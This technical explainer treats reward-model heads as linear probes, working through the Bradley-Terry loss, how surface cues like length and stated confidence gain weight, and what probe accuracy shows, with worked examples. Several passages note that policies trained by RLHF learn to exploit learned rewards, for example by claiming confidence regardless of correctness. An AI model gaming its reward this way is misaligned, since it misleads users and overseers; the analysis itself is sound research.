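# Reward heads as probes: what a reward model's score reads from its hidden states

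## How a reward model turns a conversation into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models to give answers that people prefer, mostly where a program can't check the answer, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear. Most reward models start as language models. Developers replace the part that picks the next word with the reward head, a small map, usually linear, that turns the network's internal state into the score.

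Researchers who study the insides of language models fit maps of the same form for another purpose. To find out whether a network represents the tense of a sentence, for example, they train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal states and see how often it gets the tense right. Because a reward head resembles a probe, researchers can also ask what information it picks up, where in the network that information sits, and whether good accuracy comes from the property of interest or from something correlated with it.

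### Where the training data come from

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a response that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. Because judges only compare responses, they don't have to agree on what a score of seven out of ten means.

Most later work follows the method OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward-model data covered some 33,000 prompts. Two contractors judging the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors held out from training 69.6% of the time. A reward model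 therefore matched a person's choice about as often as a second person would have, and with labels this noisy it could hardly have done much better.

Preference datasets have since grown much larger, and language models now do much of the labeling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on 26 million of them. People checked a small core of the data using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already judged, and reward models from earlier rounds helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. Curation mattered more than volume. In a trial on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a model trained on the small starting set.

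### What the scores are for

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. The reward model, instead of the human contractors, scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy can learn to write text that scores well for bad reasons, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's word choices move away from those of the model it started as.

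A current example is *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for turning an open language model into an assistant. Its earlier reinforcement-learning stages rely largely on rewards tied to checkable results, such as test suites and known answers. The final stage, RLHF, uses a reward from one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, combined with a length penalty. The developers put this stage last to limit how long the policy trained against a learned reward, which it can learn to exploit. The stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 38.6% to 53.0%. Prompts with complicated instructions proved unsuitable for this stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met all the constraints.

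Best-of-N selection uses the score without further training. The developer samples N responses to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Liu and colleagues found that, on five tasks with checkable answers, results kept improving as N grew for all their models, except for one small model on one set of science questions.

Scores can also be used to filter training data. For an earlier generation of reward models, the AI company Skywork first trained a reward model on three data sources, then used it to score a fourth, a collection of safety-related pairs. It kept only the pairs in which the chosen response outscored the rejected one. Skywork reports that the filtered data improved safety judgments and largely preserved performance elsewhere. However, this filter also removes correctly labeled pairs that the first model misjudged, so the next model has less chance to learn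 to avoid the same mistakes.

### One answer on its way through the network

The documentation for one of these models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, includes a worked example. The question is how many apples each person gets if Jane has 12, gives away 4, buys 1 and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. One response divides nine apples by three people and answers 3. The other leaves Jane out, divides by two to get 4.5, and then answers 4. Skywork reports scores of 13.6875 for the first response and −9.1875 for the second.

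To produce either number, software first joins the question and the response into one text, with markers showing who is speaking, and cuts that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each token. In this model, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the network has 32 layers, according to the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models (Nadaf, 2026).

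Every layer makes two additions to each token's vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from the tokens before it. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Since each layer adds to what is already there and does not overwrite it, the vector at any point is a running sum, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state. For the last token, after the last layer, Nadaf writes the sum as

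h_final = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ),

where h_embed is the starting vector, attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all layers. With 32 layers that makes 65 vectors. A final normalization step rescales the total before the head receives it.

The whole apparatus up to this point, from tokens to final hidden states, is the backbone. In an ordinary language model the next component is the unembedding matrix, which, in the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one number, and together these numbers determine how likely each token is to come next. A reward model needs only one number per response, so its head has a single row:

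r = w·h + b.

Here h is the hidden state that the head receives, w is the head vector, b is a constant and r is the score. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If hidden states had three entries, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. In the Skywork model, the sum has 4,096 products.

A conversation has many tokens but the head takes one vector, so every reward model needs a rule, called pooling, for reducing the tokens' hidden states to one vector. The usual choice is to take the hidden state of the last token, which is the only token that can attend to the entire conversation. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other positions.

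The head has about four thousand parameters and the backbone about eight billion. The head only measures how far the final hidden state lies along the direction w, so any checking of Jane's arithmetic has to happen in the backbone. Two very different hidden states receive the same score if they lie equally far along w. The gap of almost 23 points also doesn't show what the backbone detected. The wrong response miscounts the people and contradicts itself by computing 4.5 and concluding 4, and either flaw could have moved the hidden state.

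### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training has to turn preference pairs, which contain no scores, into a network that outputs scores. The standard bridge is a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j to p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, shows the step from there to reward models: write each strength as e^r, and the probability comes to depend only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻,

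P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. It is ln 2, or about 0.693, when the scores are equal, 0.127 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.127 when the rejected response leads by two points. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

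The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and the constant b cancels out of every comparison. The zero of the scale therefore has no meaning. Skywork's larger model, with 27 billion parameters, gives the two apple answers 0.5625 and −8.5. It ranks them in the same order as the smaller model, and its lower score for the correct answer does not indicate a less favorable rating. Averages over datasets need the same care. *Rufus-Air* reports scores from one reward model on three public preference datasets, where the chosen responses in one dataset averaged −4.23 and the rejected responses in another averaged 12.08. The first dataset consists of short exchanges and the second of long ones on different prompts, and Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero for comparing them. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues set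 a zero by shifting the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged 0.

### Reward models without a scalar head

Some reward models have no such head. Generative reward models write a judgment in words, and the developer extracts a number from it. One common way, which *RRC* (2026) uses as its baseline, is to take the probability the model gives to the token naming the preferred response. Implicit reward models derive the score from how much more likely a response is under a trained language model than under a reference model. Razin and colleagues compare these with models that have a linear head. Process reward models, which developers use for mathematics and other long reasoning, score the individual steps of a response.

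*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes scalar reward models as still the standard way to supply rewards in RLHF, but proposes an alternative, arguing that a single number compresses many kinds of preference into one. From here on, "reward model" means a model with a scalar head, because only these models have a single head vector to examine.

### The head as a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs many texts through a network with fixed weights, records a hidden state for each, and labels each text, for example as "past tense" or "present tense". The researcher then fits a small classifier or regression to predict the label from the hidden state, and tests it on new texts. The simplest classifier computes w·h + b from the hidden state h and passes the result through a sigmoid. If it is accurate on new texts, a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries is enough to predict the label.

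Like a linear probe, a linear reward head computes w·h + b, and training fits its weights to labels, which here are the judges' preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the hidden state under the head the "preference representation" and studies what it contains.

The first difference between a probe and a reward head is that training a probe leaves the backbone unchanged, while training a reward model usually updates the backbone along with the head. *CRISP* (2026), which trains models to judge cultural propriety, starts the linear head from random weights and then updates all the weights in both the head and the backbone. The backbone can therefore learn to arrange its hidden states so that a weighted sum separates good responses from bad ones. An accurate head trained this way shows what the network can represent after training on preferences, but not how much of that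 it could represent before.

Some reward models keep the backbone frozen and train only the head. *OR Else* (2026) did this with a small Llama backbone and 8,000 preference pairs. Its head is effectively a probe, although it has one hidden layer and about a million weights, while most reward heads are linear.

Probes and reward heads also differ in how people use their output. A researcher uses a probe's accuracy to draw a conclusion about the network, which leaves the texts unchanged. A reward head's output becomes a target for optimization. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it writes responses that move the hidden state further along w, and best-of-N sampling selects such responses from a set of candidates.

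This matters because of surface cues, which are properties that go with preference in the training data without making a response better. One such cue is stated confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models score otherwise identical responses higher when they end with a higher numerical confidence. In the example of Jane's apples, "3, confidence 9 out of 10" would score higher than "3, confidence 4 out of 10", even with the same arithmetic. A probe that relies on such a cue leads a researcher to a wrong conclusion, while a reward head that relies on stated confidence rewards the policy for claiming confidence on every question, including those it gets wrong.

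## The reward head as a logistic regression on pairs of answers

How strongly a reward head responds to a cue such as stated confidence depends on the training loss and on the hidden states the head receives. For a linear head on a frozen backbone, a little algebra shows how strong the response will be, because training the head is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Most developers also update the backbone, so the algebra describes only the weights the head would learn if the hidden states stayed fixed.

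### From the loss to the regression

Write h⁺ for the hidden state of the chosen answer and h⁻ for that of the rejected one. Subtracting one score from the other gives

r⁺ − r⁻ = (w·h⁺ + b) − (w·h⁻ + b) = w·(h⁺ − h⁻) = w·d,

where d is the difference between the two hidden states. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is then

L = −ln σ(w·d) = ln(1 + e^(−w·d)).

Logistic regression sets the probability of a "yes" to σ(w·x + c), where x holds the measurements and c is a constant, the intercept. Its fitted weights are the ones that make the observed labels most probable. Replacing x with d, dropping the intercept, and labeling every pair "yes" gives the loss above.

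Every label in this regression is "yes" only because of the order of subtraction, which is a convention. Subtracting the other way turns d into −d and "yes" into "no", but the loss stays the same because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). An intercept would break this symmetry by favoring whichever answer came first in the subtraction, whatever its content.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this idea to a 1973 paper by Springall, who assumed that a competitor's strength is a weighted sum of known characteristics. They contrast this with the original Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a separate strength for every competitor. Separate estimates work for public chatbot rankings, which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modeling, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, and the reward model also has to score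 answers that have never been compared. It therefore has to predict the score from features of the answer, which for a linear head are the entries of the hidden state.

### What pairwise training leaves undetermined

Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels in the subtraction, as the constant b does. For example, if part of the hidden state encodes the prompt's topic and is identical for both answers, it contributes zero to d. Training on same-prompt pairs therefore fits w only to differences between the two answers.

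This can leave arbitrary weights in the head. Suppose that both answers to every French prompt are in French and both answers to every English prompt are in English. Then d has no component along the direction in hidden-state space that separates the two languages. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the d vectors to w, so the weight along that direction stays at its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. If a policy later answers a French prompt in English, that weight raises or lowers the score, even though no judge compared a French answer with an English one.

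The regression allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would close some of these gaps. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason. Judges make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and under mild assumptions about how quality is distributed, answers to different prompts differ more on average. In one of their idealized cases, doubling the variance of quality among the answers raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. However, judges would have to compare the quality of very different kinds of answers, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

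Developers can also fix the zero of the scale by adding a penalty to the training loss. In *BaseReward*, a study of how to build reward models for prompts with images, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls them toward opposite sides of zero. Performance generally fell as they strengthened the penalty, and they left it out of their final model.

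The scale of w, unlike the zero point, affects the loss because a longer w produces more extreme probabilities. The scale doesn't matter for uses that only rank answers, such as best-of-N. Sun and colleagues point out that any transformation of the scores that preserves their order would select the same answers.

### How much weight a cue earns

Suppose the hidden state records an answer's quality and length, and the two answers in every pair differ in both. Each difference is +1 if the chosen answer has more of the property and −1 if it has less. The chosen answer is the better one in 80% of pairs and the longer one in 70%. Suppose also that the two differences are independent given the preference, so the chosen answer is longer in 70% of the pairs where it is better and in 70% of the pairs where it is worse.

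Now suppose a judge compares two new answers, A and B, where A is better and B is longer. If the judge prefers A, the chosen answer is better but shorter, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the judge prefers B, the chosen answer is worse but longer, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that the judge prefers A is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63.

The regression arrives at the same number. The logarithm of the odds splits into one term for each feature:

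ln(0.24/0.14) = ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539,

and σ(0.539) = 0.63. The optimal weights are thus 1.386 for quality and 0.847 for length, and no other weights give a lower average loss on these pairs. With only two features, the head still ranks the better answer first every time, and length changes only the size of the gap.

More cues can reverse the ranking. Suppose confident tone and heavy formatting each go with the chosen answer in 70% of pairs, again independently given the preference, so each also has a weight of 0.847. If A is better but B has all three cues, the score difference is 1.386 − 3 × 0.847 = −1.156, and the probability that A is chosen is 0.24. With only two cues, B still scores higher, and A's probability is 0.42. This result depends on the cues being independent. If long answers were always the confident and heavily formatted ones, the three cues would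 carry the same information, their weights would add up to 0.847, and A's probability would return to 0.63.

Suppose the head can no longer read quality perfectly, and the hidden states indicate the better answer in only 75% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length or preference. The indicated answer then matches the judge's choice in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of pairs, and the optimal weight on quality drops to ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619. The weight on length stays at 0.847, which is now larger than the weight on quality, so the head gives an answer that looks better in the hidden states but is shorter a 0.44 probability of winning. The head therefore ranks every pair by length, and it agrees with the judges 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% for their reward models, so an accuracy in that range doesn't rule out a head that relies mostly on cues.

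The reward head can put weight on length even when judges ignore it. Suppose judges pick the better answer in 80% of pairs, regardless of length, and the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. If the hidden states indicate quality perfectly, the optimal weight on length is zero. If they indicate quality correctly in 75% of pairs, the optimal weights are 0.47 for quality and 0.65 for length, because length then supplies information about quality that the rest of the hidden state lacks.

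A head can therefore fit its data as well as any linear head could and still reward a cue. Its score will depend more on cues when quality is hard to read from the hidden states. Training the head longer would not change this, but a backbone that made quality easier to read would.

### When some head can order every pair correctly

The weights in these examples are finite because the preferences conflict. In some pairs the judges prefer the better and longer answer, and in others the worse and shorter one. The data then contain both a difference vector d and its opposite −d, and no w can order both pairs correctly. In a small dataset with large hidden states, such conflicts can disappear. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,096 weights. If there are no more pairs than weights and no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, some w makes w·d equal to 1 for every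 pair, even if the judges chose at random. Such data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives every pair a positive w·d.

On separable data the loss has no minimum. Once w orders all pairs correctly, doubling it lowers the loss on every pair, so w grows without limit. Its direction does settle, however. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent turns w toward the solution of

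minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·d ≥ 1 for every pair,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector. The quantity w·d is the pair's margin, and the solution points in the maximum-margin direction: among all vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The theorem assumes no intercept and, for convenience, flips every example so that all labels are positive, which is exactly the form preference pairs already have.

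This happens because a pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−w·d) when its margin is large, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins. After t steps, the loss has fallen as 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w and the maximum-margin direction has typically fallen only as 1/log t. A head with negligible training loss may therefore still be far from the maximum-margin direction.

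Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam also converges to a maximum-margin solution, but one that limits the size of the largest weight instead of the vector's length. For a single pair with d = (3, 1), gradient descent starting from zero would move w along (3, 1), while Adam would converge to the direction (1, 1), which weights both differences equally.

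That proof leaves out a small constant that Adam includes in practice for numerical stability. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, included it and found that the head first comes close to Adam's own solution and does comparably well on the other measure only much later. They assumed that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that with one example per step, the limit depends on the dataset and can match that of gradient descent. The maximum-margin direction is thus a useful reference point, but we shouldn't expect a reward head trained with Adam to lie exactly along it.

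### Why large features come first

In the worked example, both features differed by one unit, but real hidden states vary much more along some directions than along others. These differences in scale don't change the final result when preferences conflict and there is no weight penalty. If the length feature were three times as large, its optimal weight would be a third as big and its effect on the score would be the same. Scale does affect the result if training stops early, if large weights are penalized, or if the data are separable.

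Early in training, large features have two advantages, a larger weight and a larger difference for that weight to multiply. When w is zero, the model assigns every pair a probability of one half, so the first step moves w by η/2 times the average of d, where η is the step size. Suppose quality differs by ±1 and matches the preference in 80% of pairs, so its average difference is 0.6, while length differs by ±3 and matches in 70%, so its average is 1.2. After one step, the weights are 0.3η for quality and 0.6η for length. Multiplied by the differences, these weights move the score by 0.3η for quality and 1.8η for length. Length therefore has six times the effect of quality after the first step, but only about 0.6 times the effect at the optimum.

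A weight penalty also penalizes large features less, because they need only a small weight to produce a given effect. The tripled length feature reaches its optimal effect of 0.847 with a weight of 0.282, whose square is 0.08. Quality needs a weight of 1.386, whose square is 1.92. Adding a fairly strong penalty of 0.1‖w‖² to the average loss shrinks the effect of quality from 1.386 to about 0.63, but that of length only from 0.847 to about 0.69. Length then has a larger effect than quality, even though quality predicts the preferences better.

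The maximum-margin solution also minimizes ‖w‖², so it favors large features in the same way. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a linear classifier in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. One feature always matched the label. Another, ten times as large, matched it in 90% of the training examples, and 298 more were pure noise. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right. When the researchers reversed the large feature so that it matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, even though the first feature still matched every label. The classifier had relied on the large feature for most examples and used the noise features to memorize the exceptions, because this took less total weight than relying on the perfect feature. This is a concern for reward heads trained on small preference datasets, because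 the 4,096 entries of w leave plenty of room to memorize exceptions.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyzed linear networks trained with a squared-error loss and found that features shared by large groups of examples are learned sooner and keep more influence after training. This imbalance can persist even when a penalty controls the margin, so margins are only part of the explanation.

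In reward models specifically, the size of the hidden-state difference determines how much each pair contributes to training. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to w has length

(1 − σ(w·d)) × ‖d‖,

the prediction error times the distance between the two hidden states. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured both parts on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, those further apart produced larger updates to the whole network. Reasoning pairs, where a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single step, lay closest together and produced the weakest updates. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a compliant answer, lay much further apart. When the researchers gave close pairs more weight and distant pairs less, reward models with 2 and 3 billion parameters improved, with gains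 above 5% on reasoning.

Studies of other networks give some reason to expect surface cues to be among a backbone's large features, though this has to be measured for each backbone. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that how simple and common a feature is, and how early the network learns it, affect how strongly it shows up in the hidden states. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that more complex features tend to be spread thinly over many directions. These biases would favor an answer's length, which is simple and present in every example, over the validity of an argument, which is complex and hard to learn.

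### Linear heads and small nonlinear ones

Some developers replace the single linear map with a small network. A typical version has two layers. A matrix W maps the hidden state to an intermediate vector, a nonlinear activation function transforms each entry, and a second set of weights v combines the results into a weighted sum, which is the score. Without the activation function, the two layers are equivalent to one linear map with weights w = Wᵀv.

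Zhang and colleagues compared seven heads on the same 7-billion-parameter text-and-image backbone, using about 200,000 preference pairs. SiLU and Tanh are common activation functions. In the table's last column, a test case counts as correct only if the model correctly ranks every answer pair in that case.

| Reward head | VL-Reward Bench, accuracy | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, accuracy | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, all pairs correct |
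|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer (linear) | 71.2 | 87.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 layers, no activation (still linear) | 71.7 | 90.0 | 71.7 |
| 2 layers, Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 | 76.1 |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 | 73.9 |
| 5 layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 | 73.9 |

They conclude that the one-layer head is the worst and the two-layer SiLU head the best. Their numbers clearly support the second claim, but the first is not quite right, since the four-layer head scores lower than the one-layer head on VL-Reward Bench. Some of the differences must also come from something other than the kinds of function a head can compute, because the two linear heads can represent exactly the same scores yet differ by 2.9 points on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. Accuracy on VL-Reward Bench drops by 5.1 points with a third SiLU layer and by another 2.3 with a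 fourth, then rises by 4.4 with a fifth. With one figure per configuration, it is hard to tell how much of the two-layer SiLU head's lead of 5 to 6 points over the one-layer head would remain if the experiment were repeated.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) made a similar comparison and found a much smaller advantage. It tested heads on a 4-billion-parameter backbone and averaged the results over six benchmarks. A head with SiLU activation scored 64.8%, a linear head 64.0%, and a head with Tanh 60.5%. Heads with two other activation functions also scored lower than the linear head.

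Both of these studies trained the backbone along with the head. The evidence that nonlinearity helps is no stronger when the hidden states are fixed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model to estimate the reward its answers would earn. A linear regression's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.834, compared with 0.754 to 0.814 for seven nonlinear networks, although the best of these networks had a slightly smaller average error. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model predicted 66% of preferences in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 62% for a reward model made by fine-tuning all of GPT-2, which is a weak baseline because it dates from 2019.

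Nonlinear heads may also depend more on large features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on artificial data with two informative features. The larger feature was never more reliable than the other, and was often less reliable. Linear models used the two features in roughly the same proportions as an optimal classifier. Networks with one nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the larger feature, and deeper networks did so even more. Unlike these linear models, Puli and colleagues' linear classifier relied heavily on a large feature, but the datasets differed. Hermann and colleagues had 3,200 examples, 100 dimensions and no perfect feature, so their linear models had little opportunity to memorize exceptions and the data largely determined the weights.

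A nonlinear head is harder to interpret. With a linear head, moving the hidden state one unit along a direction u changes the score by w·u for every answer. With a two-layer head, the change depends on the starting point. The slope of SiLU is about 1.09 at an input of 2 and about −0.09 at an input of −2, so a shift toward greater length that raises one answer's score might slightly lower another's. Instead of a single head vector, each answer has its own local direction, which researchers can compute as the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state. Training also stops being a regression on differences, because the parts of the hidden state that both answers share no longer cancel. Two pairs with the same d can have different score gaps, and shared parts, such as the topic of the prompt, can change how much a cue affects the score.

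The reward model ArmoRM has 19 linear outputs for different objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Its head is therefore still linear for any given prompt, but the direction varies between prompts. For analyses that need one direction for the whole model, Nadaf's library averages the 19 output vectors, which only approximates the direction for any particular prompt.

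## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A linear head vector specifies exactly how a reward model turns its final hidden state into a score, but its weights don't show which properties of a response affect that score. To find out whether the score depends on correctness, length or confident tone, researchers first have to find these properties in the hidden states, usually with probes. People who study language models have long argued about what an accurate probe proves, and most of their warnings also apply to probes for preference.

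### Information the network holds but does not use

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden state. The network uses the property if changing how the hidden state represents it would change the output. Suppose hidden states have two entries, one for an answer's quality and one for its tense, and the head vector is (1, 0). A probe that reads the second entry always predicts the tense correctly, but tense has no effect on the score because the head multiplies that entry by zero.

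Large networks show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model chose the wrong answer from several candidates. In one task, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the chance rate. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-1B predicted sequences poorly even though a probe could read from the model the ideal estimate of the hidden process that generated them. Interventions on that estimate failed completely, even when the researchers replaced the whole residual-stream vector.

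A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the predicted count, although probes found little information about the count there. A reward model's score may therefore still depend on length even if a probe fails to find length in its hidden states.

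With a linear reward head, the last step is easy to check. Let u be a direction of length one along which a probe reads some property. Removing that direction replaces h with h − (u·h)u and changes the score by

−(w·u)(u·h).

If w·u is zero, the head does not use the direction u. The backbone may still have used the property in an earlier layer to compute something the head reads, so this check tests only for direct use by the head.

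In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned removal into a general test. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the final hidden states of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated both steps until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

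| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
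| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing the 12-class part of speech lowered that accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Erasing those relations meant removing 738 directions from hidden states with only 768 entries, which destroys nearly everything in them, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage.

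The result for phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the table. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. Similarly, a cue that has no effect on a reward model's scores for short factual answers may affect its scores for essays.

Removing a property from the hidden states takes out only what linear classifiers can find, and it also takes out anything correlated with that. If long answers in the data are also more thorough, removing length removes some information about thoroughness. Researchers also cannot replace the removal test by adding up what each part of the network contributes along w. In two reward models, Nadaf found that these contributions did not predict how much the score changed when he swapped a part's activations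 for those from another answer.

### Control tasks

A probe may also be accurate because of its own capacity to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from a set of 45 and using that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task the probe's selectivity.

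A linear probe on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one nonlinear hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its part-of-speech accuracy.

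Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, even though other evidence suggested it relied on the network more than competing probes did. The paper's explanation is that hidden states can contain the information a control task needs. A high control score can therefore come from either the probe's capacity or the hidden states.

A good control tests for the shortcut that a particular dataset allows. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same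 position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

A similar control could work for preference data. If the answers come from 20 language models, a researcher can rank the models at random and relabel every pair so that the answer from the higher-ranked model wins. A probe that predicts these labels on new prompts must be detecting which model wrote each answer. A probe's accuracy on real preferences might then come partly from recognizing the style of the stronger models.

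### A preference probe that fell from 95% to 65%

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, asked whether the hidden states of a language model not trained as a reward model show which of two answers a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, in which paired conversations differ only in the final answer.

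Kirin froze the model and trained three readouts. Two were linear probes: one read the difference between two answers' hidden states, averaged over many tokens, and the other labeled single answers as chosen or rejected. The third, a nonlinear network called the evaluator, read both answers and gave a score, where a positive score favored the answer shown first. The paper's third version, from November 2026, replaces the results reported in the first.

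| Readout | Version 1 (%) | Version 3 (%) | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2 | 64.7 | Preferred answer always shown first |
| Linear probe on differences | 84.5 | 61.5 | Training pairs reappeared in the test |
| Linear probe on single answers | 21.75 | 54.9 | Training pairs reappeared in the test |

Kirin trained the evaluator with the answers in random order but tested it with the preferred answer always first. Repeating that test on all 8,552 test pairs gave 94.9% accuracy, but putting the preferred answer second gave 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picked the first answer in both orders.

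If s(A, B) is the score with A shown first, it splits into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on order:

content = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)], order = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)].

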